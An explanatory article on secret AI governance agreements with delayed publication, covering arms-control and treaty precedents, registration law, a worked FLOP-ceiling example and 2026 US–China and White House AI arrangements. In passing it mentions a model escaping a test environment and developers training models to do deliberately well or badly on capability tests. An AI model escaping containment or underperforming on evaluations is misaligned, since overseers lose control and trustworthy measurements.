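# Confidential agreements with delayed publication in AI governance

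## What a confidential agreement with delayed publication is

A confidential agreement with delayed publication, or deferred-disclosure agreement, is an agreement that the parties keep wholly or partly secret when they make it, with terms that set when they will publish it. The disclosure condition is the date, event or decision that makes publication due. A condition that depends on something happening, such as a breach, rather than on a date is called a trigger event. In AI governance, the parties would be governments or AI developers, and the agreement would limit AI development or provide a way to check it. No AI agreement of this kind appears to be public, though one could be in effect and still secret. The precedents come from diplomacy, arms control, commercial law and cryptography.

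States have long made secret agreements. *Secrecy among Friends* (Kuo 2020) finds that more than 80 percent of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or completely secret, though secret alliances are rare in other periods. Other kinds of secret agreement remain common. *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (Deeks 2017) estimates that the United States concludes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year, and probably many more that bind only politically. Those that have come to light concern intelligence, military cooperation, nuclear weapons, restrictions on the use of conventional weapons, and economic commitments. The public usually learns of such agreements through a leak or because a government decides, years later, to declassify the papers. In a confidential agreement with delayed publication, the parties agree at the start that it will be published, and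 each has an obligation to the others to keep it secret until then and to publish it afterwards.

### Four things that can be secret

Parties to a "secret agreement" can separately hide four things: that the agreement exists, who is party to it, what it says, and the record of compliance (the declarations, inspection results and complaints produced while it is in force).

Under the UKUSA agreement of 1946, Britain and the United States share intercepted communications. Both governments agreed to keep its existence secret from third parties. Britain's GCHQ did not acknowledge the agreement until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*, although its existence had long been common knowledge by then. On 24 June 2010, the NSA announced the release of the papers from 1940 to 1956 in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

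Parties who want to hide an agreement's existence may need a second document to do so. On 26 April 1915 Britain, France, Italy and Russia declared that none of them would make a separate peace during the war. The same day they signed a second declaration, agreeing only that the first should remain secret. The second declaration has its own treaty record, the UK Parliament's *Declaration between Great Britain, France, Italy and Russia*, and Britain printed it in 1920. If a drafter puts the duty of secrecy in a separate document, both documents have to be kept secret and later published.

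Legal scholars call a secret deep when outsiders do not know that anything is being kept from them, and shallow when they know that a secret exists but not what it contains. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) treats these as the ends of a continuum and places a state secret on it by four measures: how many people know of it, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they know it. The UKUSA agreement became a shallower secret over decades before any of its text was published. Pozen finds deep secrets much harder to justify than shallow ones, because people cannot question a decision they do not suspect exists. An announced agreement with a sealed text is a shallow secret. A disclosure condition fixes in advance when the public will know, which is the last of Pozen's four measures.

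Hiding a party's identity makes sense when a government would accept a commitment but does not want to be seen doing so. Deeks gives this as one of the ordinary reasons for secrecy, because the partner state fears that publicity would look like a surrender of sovereignty or expose a weakness. Her examples of secret American agreements include some with Pakistan and Tunisia related to drone flights. The host government's consent was probably more sensitive than the flights themselves, which are hard to conceal. An AI equivalent would be an announcement that "several leading developers" had accepted a limit, without naming them.

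An agreement's terms can stay secret even when its existence is widely known. Libya's 2003 agreement to give up its nuclear weapons programme was world news, but its text had still not been released by 2016, according to Jim Walsh, an arms control researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His remarks, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Jim Walsh Quoted in Foreign Policy Magazine on Iran Deal* (2016), include the broader claim that every nuclear agreement has had confidential annexes. This is one expert's generalisation to a journalist, and confirming it would require a survey of the treaties.

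A public deal can also depend on a secret side agreement, which the same parties make but leave out of the main text. The best-known case is the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. The Soviet Union publicly agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and the United States publicly pledged not to invade the island. The Kennedy administration also privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. This promise was a deep secret, because readers of the public terms had no reason to think them incomplete.

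When rivals publish only part of an agreement, they most often keep the compliance record confidential. New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* that limited strategic nuclear arms from 2011 until February 2026, was public, including limits such as 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under Article VII, which covered the data the two sides exchanged, either side could publish the total numbers of deployed missiles, bombers and warheads. Each could also publish what it liked about its own forces, but both had to agree before either released geographic coordinates, site diagrams or the identifiers of individual weapons.

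Its predecessor, START I, came with an actual timetable for release. The two sides sent each other notifications, formal messages reporting changes to their forces, and in May 1994 they agreed on an annex about publishing them, which survives as the US State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). They sorted the notifications into groups:

- Some were not for release at all, among them reports of flight tests and of the accidental loss of a weapon.
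- Most, including the regular updates of each side's numbers, became releasable three months after the activity they described had ended.
- A smaller group, such as movements of mobile missile launchers, became releasable after the same three months unless the side that had supplied the information objected. It could then block release for any period it chose, or until further notice.

Names, passport numbers and coordinates stayed out of the public record for every group. In the annex, two adversaries agreed in writing on a delay, when it would start, and a right of veto, which together are most of what a disclosure condition needs. They applied these only to data, under a treaty whose text was public. The annex is weaker evidence on whether they would have accepted the same arrangement for the treaty's terms.

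### Who makes the agreement

Confidential agreements between states have the longest record. In July 2017 the United States and Russia secretly agreed to bar Iranian-backed fighters from certain areas of Syria. In 2013 and 2014 Qatar secretly promised its Gulf neighbours to limit its help to groups hostile to them, and Deeks thinks its failure to comply may have contributed to their later quarrel. For AI there are only proposals. The most detailed is a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The draft provides for a coalition led by the United States and China, though Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

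A government can also make an agreement with developers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The document is under 400 words long. According to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, it calls for internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats and for the firms to stop their systems from unintentionally hacking others. It also provides for outside auditors and regular meetings, but contains no mechanism for holding a firm liable. At a later meeting with administration officials, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of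 AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is public and sets no ceiling on training, but it shows the US government and the leading firms agreeing on a short text first and adding dates later.

The third possibility is an agreement among only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The nearest recent example involves four companies that build AI systems at scale. InfoCom's *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to a common signal that publishers can use to keep their content out of future training. Anthropic had already begun to apply it, Microsoft set a start date of 1 February 2027, and Google said only that it would follow during 2027. Such a commitment has to be public because publishers cannot use a signal they have not heard of, but a limit on the companies' own training can work even if only the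 parties know about it.

A pacing agreement is an agreement between frontier developers, or between states, to slow the advance of AI capabilities. Some heads of AI companies have publicly called for pacing, but these calls are not binding.

### What the parties would limit, and how they would check it

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes, and a FLOP threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about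 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would have prohibited both runs.

States and developers might want a limit for several reasons. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers will build systems they cannot control, but they also worry about misuse by criminals, mass unemployment and instability between the great powers. Acting alone achieves little. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A developer that worries about the risks but expects its rivals to continue faces the same problem, which is the usual argument for an agreement. An agreement also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that checking compliance could expose sensitive information. Experts also disagree widely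 about how likely a catastrophe is, so a party may sign for reasons its partners do not share.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Under the START treaties, each side inspected the other's bases and watched them by satellite. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) uses this contrast to argue that AI agreements will need strong verification too. For training runs, chips are the natural thing to check because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues therefore propose locating existing chips, tracking new production and monitoring what the chips are doing.

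FLOP thresholds become less effective over time because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a training run at a fixed ceiling could achieve after one year what would have required about three times as much computation at the start. This is less of a problem for a one-year limit than for a ten-year limit.

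### A worked example

Suppose three frontier developers, A, B and C, agree that none of them will start a training run above 10^27 FLOP for 12 months. They will publish the agreement after 24 months, or earlier if a trigger event occurs.

The ceiling is a thousand times higher than the one in the draft treaty. Assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need about 32,000 years to reach it, and 100,000 chips would need just under four months. A run of that size is hard to hide from a rival who knows where the chips are. The wording has gaps that a lawyer for A would notice. The promise covers only starting a run, so a run already under way at signing may continue, and the promise doesn't define where one run ends and the next begins.

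The limit expires at month 12, but publication is scheduled for month 24, so the parties spend the second year keeping the text of an expired limit secret. Only a trigger event can reveal a breach to outsiders while the limit is in force. Until then, A, B and C face little audience cost, the political or reputational damage from being seen to break a promise, because the public does not know what they promised.

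They might also use a custodian, a third party that holds the sealed text or part of its key and releases it when a disclosure condition is met. On the day they sign, they could publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but lets anyone confirm later that the wording hasn't changed.

In a variant of the example, two states each promise that no developer under their jurisdiction will start a training run above 10^27 FLOP for the same 12 months. As in the original example, they will publish the agreement after 24 months, or earlier if a trigger event occurs.

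### Questions for the drafter

The choice of what to hide comes first because it narrows most of the later ones. From there a drafter has to answer, in order:

1. Which of the four things will the parties keep secret, and from whom?
2. If the parties are governments, what legal form can the agreement take?
3. If they are developers, what does the law allow them to agree on, and to conceal?
4. Why would each party keep a promise that the public cannot see?
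5. How will anyone prove, at publication, that the text is the one the parties signed?
6. How can the parties check compliance without revealing the terms to the people who do the checking?
7. How is the secret most likely to leak, and what will the parties say and do when it does?
8. What happens if a party breaks the agreement, or if new leaders take over who never made the promise?
9. Which dates, events or decisions make publication due, and who determines that one of them has occurred?

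## Deciding what to keep secret and from whom

Some arguments for secrecy support private talks and others support protecting the information that the parties exchange, but few justify hiding the agreed limit itself. A drafter therefore has to compare the harm of publishing each item in the agreement with the harm of concealing it.

### The case for secrecy

Negotiators often find it easier to make concessions in private. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) explains this with a game-theoretic model in which each negotiator represents constituents who are unsure whether their representative shares their interests. If the talks are open, representatives can show loyalty by taking a hard line, even when they know this makes a deal less likely. If the talks are closed, constituents see only the result, so representatives gain less from posturing, but constituents also find it harder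 to catch a representative who is serving someone else.

This argument supports private talks but doesn't require a secret result. An American official could concede a lower training ceiling to China in private, and both governments could publish the ceiling the next day. Malis and Smith (2021) come closer to justifying hidden terms. In their model, a leader makes a concession to a foreign power in return for a diplomatic visit, while a domestic challenger looks for signs of weakness. If the challenger can watch the bargaining, the terms send a good or bad signal about the leader, who does better not to bargain. If the challenger sees the visit but has only some chance of learning the size of the concession, the exchange becomes possible. The foreign power always gains from the exchange in the model, so a deal that secrecy makes possible isn't necessarily good for the public in both countries.

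Opening talks to the public can also leave less to publish later. *Negotiating with your mouth full* examines negotiations in the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, including the use of informal breaks. It argues that opening formal meetings to the public gives negotiators a reason to move sensitive discussions out of public view. For an agreement with delayed publication, a closed meeting with minutes is more useful than an open one where the real bargaining happens over an unrecorded lunch.

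Governments also hold back useful information unless someone can protect it. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A state that detects a hidden nuclear site may want to report it, but the report could expose the satellite or informant that found it. Companies face the same problem when proof that a government broke a trade rule would reveal their own business secrets. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma by receiving the information in confidence. They examine nuclear proliferation, war crimes, trade and foreign investment, and find that governments and firms disclose more to organisations that can protect the information. However, outsiders cannot check the evidence, and the states with the best intelligence gain influence.

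This argument applies well to AI incidents, because a developer that explains how its model escaped from a test environment also describes a weakness that others could exploit. It is a reason to keep the compliance record confidential, but not to hide a number such as 10^27 FLOP, which exposes no source or weakness.

Deeks makes the broader claim that some secret agreements help to prevent conflict. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's private promise to remove US missiles from Turkey gave the Soviet leadership something in return for its withdrawal, and secrecy let him avoid appearing to trade away an ally's defences. Deeks draws her evidence from agreements that leaked or that governments declassified. This evidence shows that secrecy can help, but not how often, because it leaves out agreements that failed and never came to light. Unlike a promise not to start a large AI training run,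 the missile promise could also be completed. The United States had removed the missiles from Turkey by April 1963, and the Soviet Union could see that it had.

### The case for publicity

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for secret plans in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could not be carried out once the principle behind it was public. A plan that has to stay hidden because everyone would resist it is probably unjust to everyone. Three developers who secretly agreed to hold back new models to raise prices would fail the test, because their customers would object if they knew.

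A strict reading of the test also seems to rule out a safety limit that the parties hide only to stop a rival from exploiting it. Philosophers who accept some state secrecy usually reply that the test should apply to the rule of secrecy, not to each secret. For example, everyone can know that inspectors arrive unannounced without knowing when they will next come. Similarly, A, B and C from the worked example could announce that they have accepted a limit and will seal its size for 24 months, and defend that decision publicly. They can't do this if they hide the agreement's existence. An agreement can still pass the test and be unjust because, as Kant pointed out, a party strong enough to ignore opposition can safely announce an unjust plan.

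Publicity also matters for democratic consent. Citizens cannot vote against a limit they have never heard of, and a limit on AI training harms some of them, including patients who would have benefited from getting a medical tool sooner. Anger at the secret alliances that preceded the First World War led to the League of Nations rule requiring treaties to be published, which the United Nations later adopted in a weaker form.

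Secrecy can also harm parties outside the agreement. The World Trade Organization requires governments in a dispute to first consult each other in private. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* acknowledges evidence that states settle more readily this way, but it uses product-level trade flows in disputes since 1995 to argue that privacy also lets the two sides make deals at the expense of other countries. Under a confidential AI agreement, a chipmaker might expand production for very large training runs in the same year that its three biggest customers had promised not to start any. A smaller developer might suspect that the three had also agreed on prices or on who would hire whom, but it couldn't check without seeing the text.

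A secret limit also cannot reassure outsiders or persuade them to join. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later, without a treaty or inspections. He could respond quickly because the American offer was public and specific. But the two countries had been negotiating arms reductions for years, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to worry about weapons in republics that were breaking away. AI rivals with no such history might respond differently.

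### Secrecy now and review later

In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), the political scientist Michael Colaresi accepts that democracies need secrets for their security and that leaders can use the same secrecy to hide incompetence or corruption. He proposes allowing secrecy but guaranteeing later review through legislatures with the power to investigate, freedom-of-information laws that cover security matters, and a free press. Leaders who expect the records to come out have less to gain from abusing secrecy, so citizens who know this have more reason to trust them in the meantime.

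Colaresi reports that democracies with stronger oversight of this kind have publics more willing to support defence efforts, and get better results in international disputes, than those with weaker oversight. Countries with strong oversight may differ in other ways that explain this correlation, but it is still evidence against the common assumption that later disclosure must weaken a state.

A publication date in an agreement resembles the later review that Colaresi describes, but it is harder to enforce. In his account, people outside the government can force it to release the papers. Publication under an agreement depends on the parties, who may both prefer to postpone it once the date arrives. Someone else therefore needs the power to release the text without their consent.

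Colaresi's argument also assumes that the review has consequences. American voters can punish a president who made a foolish secret promise, if the text comes out while the president or the party is still seeking votes. Chinese citizens have no comparable election, and nobody votes for the head of an AI company. For A, B and C, the consequences would have to come from customers, investors, employees and regulators. A review two years later may also be too late to help if the fear is an irreversible accident.

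### Publishing a pause or a threshold

If a fourth developer, D, has not signed the agreement in the worked example but learns its terms on the first day, D knows that a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would be twice as large as any its rivals may start for a year. With the 100,000 chips assumed earlier, the run would take just under eight months, so D could start any time in the first four months and finish before the limit expired. States face a similar danger. A 12-month pause by the United States alone would last twice as long as the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate.

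If A, B and C hide the limit, D loses this advantage but also has no chance to reciprocate. How much this matters depends on what drives D's pace. A developer that is already using all the chips and money it can get cannot speed up much, so hiding the limit from it achieves little. A developer that is racing mainly out of fear of its rivals might slow down if it knew that they had. Secrecy is most useful against a developer that has spare capacity and would use a rival's pause to get ahead.

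The parties can express this as a rough calculation. Suppose publication leads D to reciprocate with probability *p*, bringing benefit *R*, and to sprint with probability *q*, doing harm *S*, and that otherwise D changes nothing. Publishing is then better than hiding when *pR* > *qS*. If a sprint would do three times as much harm as reciprocation would do good, the parties should publish only if they think reciprocation is more than three times as likely as a sprint. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but writing them down forces the parties to say what they expect D to do.

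A, B and C could publish part of their agreement, announcing that a limit exists but sealing its size and dates. D would then know that its rivals are holding back, but not what size of training run would beat them. They could offer to show D the limit if it enters talks to join and promises confidentiality. D might enter talks just to learn the limit, so the parties could begin with a wide range, such as 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP, and give the exact figure when D is ready to sign.

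Some agreements would limit what a model can do instead of how much computation goes into it, and publishing such a capability threshold can reveal dangerous information. For example, a promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through a particular step in making a pathogen shows readers which step is the obstacle. The test questions may give away even more, and developers who have them can deliberately train a model to do well or badly on them. But if the threshold is completely secret, independent researchers cannot judge whether it is too lax, and developers outside the agreement cannot know how to avoid crossing it. The parties can publish the category, such as help with biological weapons, and seal the detailed description, the test questions and the pass mark.

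A FLOP ceiling is much safer to publish because it doesn't tell anyone how to build a dangerous model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, publishes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The reason to keep a ceiling secret is competitive, and it fades once the ceiling has expired.

### The US–China incident channel

The closest current example between states is the AI arrangement that the United States and China announced in September 2026. The two governments have made its existence public but not its working terms. President Trump and President Xi met at the White House on 24 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to communicate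 about AI incidents. According to the fact sheet, the next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stan reports that before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. By mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly what they would report, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

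Outsiders cannot tell whether the governments have secretly agreed on these details or have not agreed on them at all. The second looks more likely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Outsiders would not have this doubt about the agreement if the governments had announced that a complete text existed and when they would publish it.

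The two governments describe even the public part differently. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Xi as saying that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and prevent misuse together. In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes found no mention of testing in China's public summary.

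Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of the Asia-Pacific summit. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua mentioned neither the incident channel nor military AI.

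The main AI result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC in a television interview that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", but later said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the second version, an officer could approve an operation and leave every later choice of target to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

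The Shenzhen meeting therefore produced a spoken understanding that only one side has described in public. No threshold or procedure for the incident channel has been published. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne reported a session of the new dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they want to publish the military understanding, they will first have to agree on a written text.

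Domestic politics may explain some of the vagueness, though no official has given this as the reason. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. An administration that takes this position in public might find a detailed written commitment to China embarrassing, and Deeks describes embarrassment as one of the reasons for secrecy.

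Some terms, such as an alert threshold, are worth hiding from some people but not from others. If the governments published the threshold, someone who wanted to provoke a crisis would know how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, and someone who wanted to avoid attention would know what to stay below. But engineers at AI companies will often be the first to notice an incident, and they can't report it promptly if they don't know what counts. The governments could announce that the channel exists and what general types of incident it covers, give developers the exact threshold in confidence, and keep the content of individual alerts secret.

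### Choices for the worked example

The question of who needs to know also arises for A, B and C. The staff who plan training runs and the executives who approve the spending have to know the ceiling. In the two-state variant, each government would also have to tell the developers in its jurisdiction, since they must obey it. A few dozen or a few hundred people would then share the secret, and the drafter should plan for a group of that size.

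The choices below assume that D has spare capacity and that A, B and C have no strong reason to expect D to reciprocate. If they did expect D to reciprocate, they should publish the ceiling and the dates at the start.

| Item | Harm from publishing it | Harm from hiding it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the agreement exists | D learns that its rivals have accepted a limit and may speed up | Nobody outside can question the agreement or ask to join it | Publish on signing |
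| The names of A, B and C | Investors may press a named company to withdraw | Outsiders cannot tell whose conduct to watch | Publish on signing |
| The ceiling of 10^27 FLOP | D can plan a run just above it | D cannot match it, and researchers cannot judge whether it is too high | Seal until month 24; show it earlier to a developer that is ready to join |
| The start and end of the 12-month limit | D knows how long its opportunity will last | Suppliers and customers may make plans on false assumptions | Seal until month 24 |
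| The publication date | D may guess that the limit ends by then | Nobody outside can notice if the parties fail to publish | Publish on signing |
| The trigger events | Someone may stage or conceal an event to control when the text comes out | Outsiders cannot tell when early publication is due | Publish in general terms; seal the details until month 24 |
| The compliance record | Rivals and attackers learn where the chips are and how the models are built | Outsiders have to take the parties' word that they complied | Publish a summary at month 24; keep sites and security details secret |

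## Choosing a legal form for governments

Governments may lawfully keep an agreement secret, but its legal form determines who has to see it, how long the text can remain unpublished and what one party can do if another breaks it. Two governments can choose between a binding agreement and a text that records their intentions without creating legal duties. When a government makes an agreement with developers in its own country, treaty law doesn't apply, and the public's access depends on domestic rules about government records.

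### The duty to register treaties

Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it. It added: "No such treaty or international engagement shall be binding until so registered." Read literally, this let a state escape a secret treaty it regretted by pointing out that nobody had registered it. Lawyers argued between the wars over whether that reading was correct.

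Article 102 of the UN Charter kept the duty to register treaties but weakened the penalty for not registering them. Members must register treaties "as soon as possible", and the UN publishes them. An unregistered treaty still binds its parties, but they cannot invoke it before a UN organ, such as the Security Council or the International Court of Justice.

The Court confirmed this in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands and a sea boundary. In December 1990 their foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha, which allowed the dispute to go to the Court after May 1991. Qatar registered the minutes with the UN in June 1991 and sued in July. Bahrain objected that the minutes only recorded a conversation, that its minister had never meant to sign a treaty, and that Qatar had registered them late. In 1994 the Court ruled that the minutes were a binding agreement because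 they listed commitments that both sides had accepted. It also held that late registration, or none at all, has no "consequence for the actual validity of the agreement".

A government that wants a non-binding text should therefore say so in the text, because a court may give little weight to what a minister later claims to have meant. The ruling also suggests that two states could keep a binding treaty secret for 24 months, then register it and rely on it before the Court.

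Losing access to UN organs would matter little to the United States and China, because neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and each can veto a Security Council resolution. They could also agree to arbitrate disputes, since an arbitration tribunal isn't a UN organ.

A clause that postpones publication conflicts with the UN Charter, which requires states to register treaties "as soon as possible". That phrase sets no fixed deadline, and governments often register treaties late, but when a treaty forbids registration for 24 months, the delay is planned. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other international agreement, so if one state registered the treaty in month 3, the other would have a weak legal case for calling that a breach of the secrecy clause.

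### How governments adapted

*The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (2017), by Megan Donaldson, a historian of international law, traces how foreign ministries responded to these rules. Publication became the norm for treaties, but secret agreements survived. Officials narrowly interpreted the duty to register treaties and moved sensitive promises into informal texts that they could treat as exempt.

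Some governments disclosed only that an agreement existed. In 1920 France and Belgium registered an exchange of letters with the League of Nations confirming that they had made a defensive military agreement, but kept the military terms secret. This resembles the announced agreement with a sealed text described earlier, except that it had no publication date. Flemish politicians suspected for years that the secret terms committed Belgium to more than its government admitted.

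Governments do not have to register non-binding texts, because the duty to register covers only binding agreements. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states set out principles for security and cooperation in Europe, says that it is not eligible for registration under Article 102. The signatories published it anyway, but two governments could use the same wording in a text they wanted to seal.

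### What American law requires

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Presidents usually avoid this vote by making executive agreements, which also bind the United States internationally and now account for more than 90 percent of its binding agreements. To let Congress keep track of them, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of each agreement within 60 days of its taking effect.

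In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (2020), Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith examined how well the State Department reported executive agreements to Congress and published them. They sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the memoranda that the department had sent to Congress with each agreement. Using thousands of these memoranda, covering almost three decades, they compared what the department reported with what it published and checked the laws it cited as authority. They found late reports, many unpublished agreements and some citations that did not support the agreement. Their evidence cannot show how many agreements officials never reported.

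Congress then rewrote the Act, with effect from September 2023. The main duties are now:

- Once a month, the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the agreements concluded in the previous month, with their texts and the legal authority for them.
- It must publish a binding agreement on its website within 120 days of the agreement taking effect.
- It must report and publish non-binding instruments on a similar schedule if they could significantly affect US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks in writing.

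A non-binding agreement with China to limit AI training would almost certainly meet the foreign policy test. However, the rules on non-binding instruments exclude those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Which agency signs can therefore determine whether Congress sees the text.

The duty to publish does not apply to a text that contains classified information, although Congress still receives it. This exception is broad enough to cover a sealed AI limit, and Deeks's estimate of about a dozen secret binding agreements a year suggests that classifying an agreement is routine. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, requires an official who classifies a document to name a date or event for declassifying it. This comes close to a disclosure condition, but officials can extend the period, and declassifying a document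 permits its release but does not require it. The order also forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so an administration that classified a limit only because it disliked being seen to agree with China would violate the order.

### What Chinese law requires

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to publish in its gazette the treaties it ratifies. The State Council, China's cabinet, sets the rules for publishing other treaties, and the Foreign Ministry registers treaties with the UN. The law covers treaties and other instruments of the same nature, so ministries can make non-binding arrangements outside it.

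China's state secrets law protects information that the country has promised a foreign government it will keep secret, so a confidentiality clause can justify classification. The usual maximum periods are 30, 20 and 10 years for the three levels of secrecy. Within these limits, the agency that classifies a document must set a period, a date or a condition for declassifying it. Chinese and American officials could therefore each mark their copy for declassification at month 24. Outsiders would have much less power to enforce this in China than in the United States, because Chinese citizens have no effective way to sue for a national security document.

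### Comparing the forms

The table applies these rules to the two-state variant of the worked example.

| Form | Who in Congress sees the text | When American law requires publication | What a wronged state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The Senate, which must approve it | Within 120 days of taking effect, unless classified | Go to arbitration if the treaty allows it, or to a UN organ after registration |
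| Binding executive agreement | Leaders and two committees, through the monthly report | Within 120 days of taking effect, unless classified | The same as under a treaty |
| Non-binding instrument | The same leaders and committees, unless it falls outside the Act | On a similar schedule, unless classified or outside the Act | Protest, publish the evidence or stop complying itself |

A non-binding text avoids the conflict with the Charter but also makes the promise to publish non-binding. The governments could solve this by using two documents. The first would be a short binding agreement, public and registered, that says a sealed text exists and commits them to publish it after 24 months or when a trigger event occurs. The second, the sealed text, would contain the ceiling and state that it creates no legal obligations. Neither government could then bring a legal claim against the other for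 exceeding the ceiling. This is a small loss, because the two states would probably never take such a claim to court.

Each government would also need power over its own developers. Events in Washington in June 2026 show how quickly the United States can use such power. They also show that a government can make rules with a few companies and not let anyone else read them.

### The unpublished American framework

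On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to measure AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose these partners together. The order classifies the measurements but not the framework. It says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing of AI models.

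Ten days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued the government, so its filings present one side. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

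These events make it harder to judge how voluntary the framework is. It depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", a person familiar with the discussions told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A developer that had just watched officials shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon had a strong reason to want the government's favor.

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and that a White House official said on 3 August that it was complete. The next day, officials went through it with a small group of companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them and reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. *'Baffling':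 White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft.

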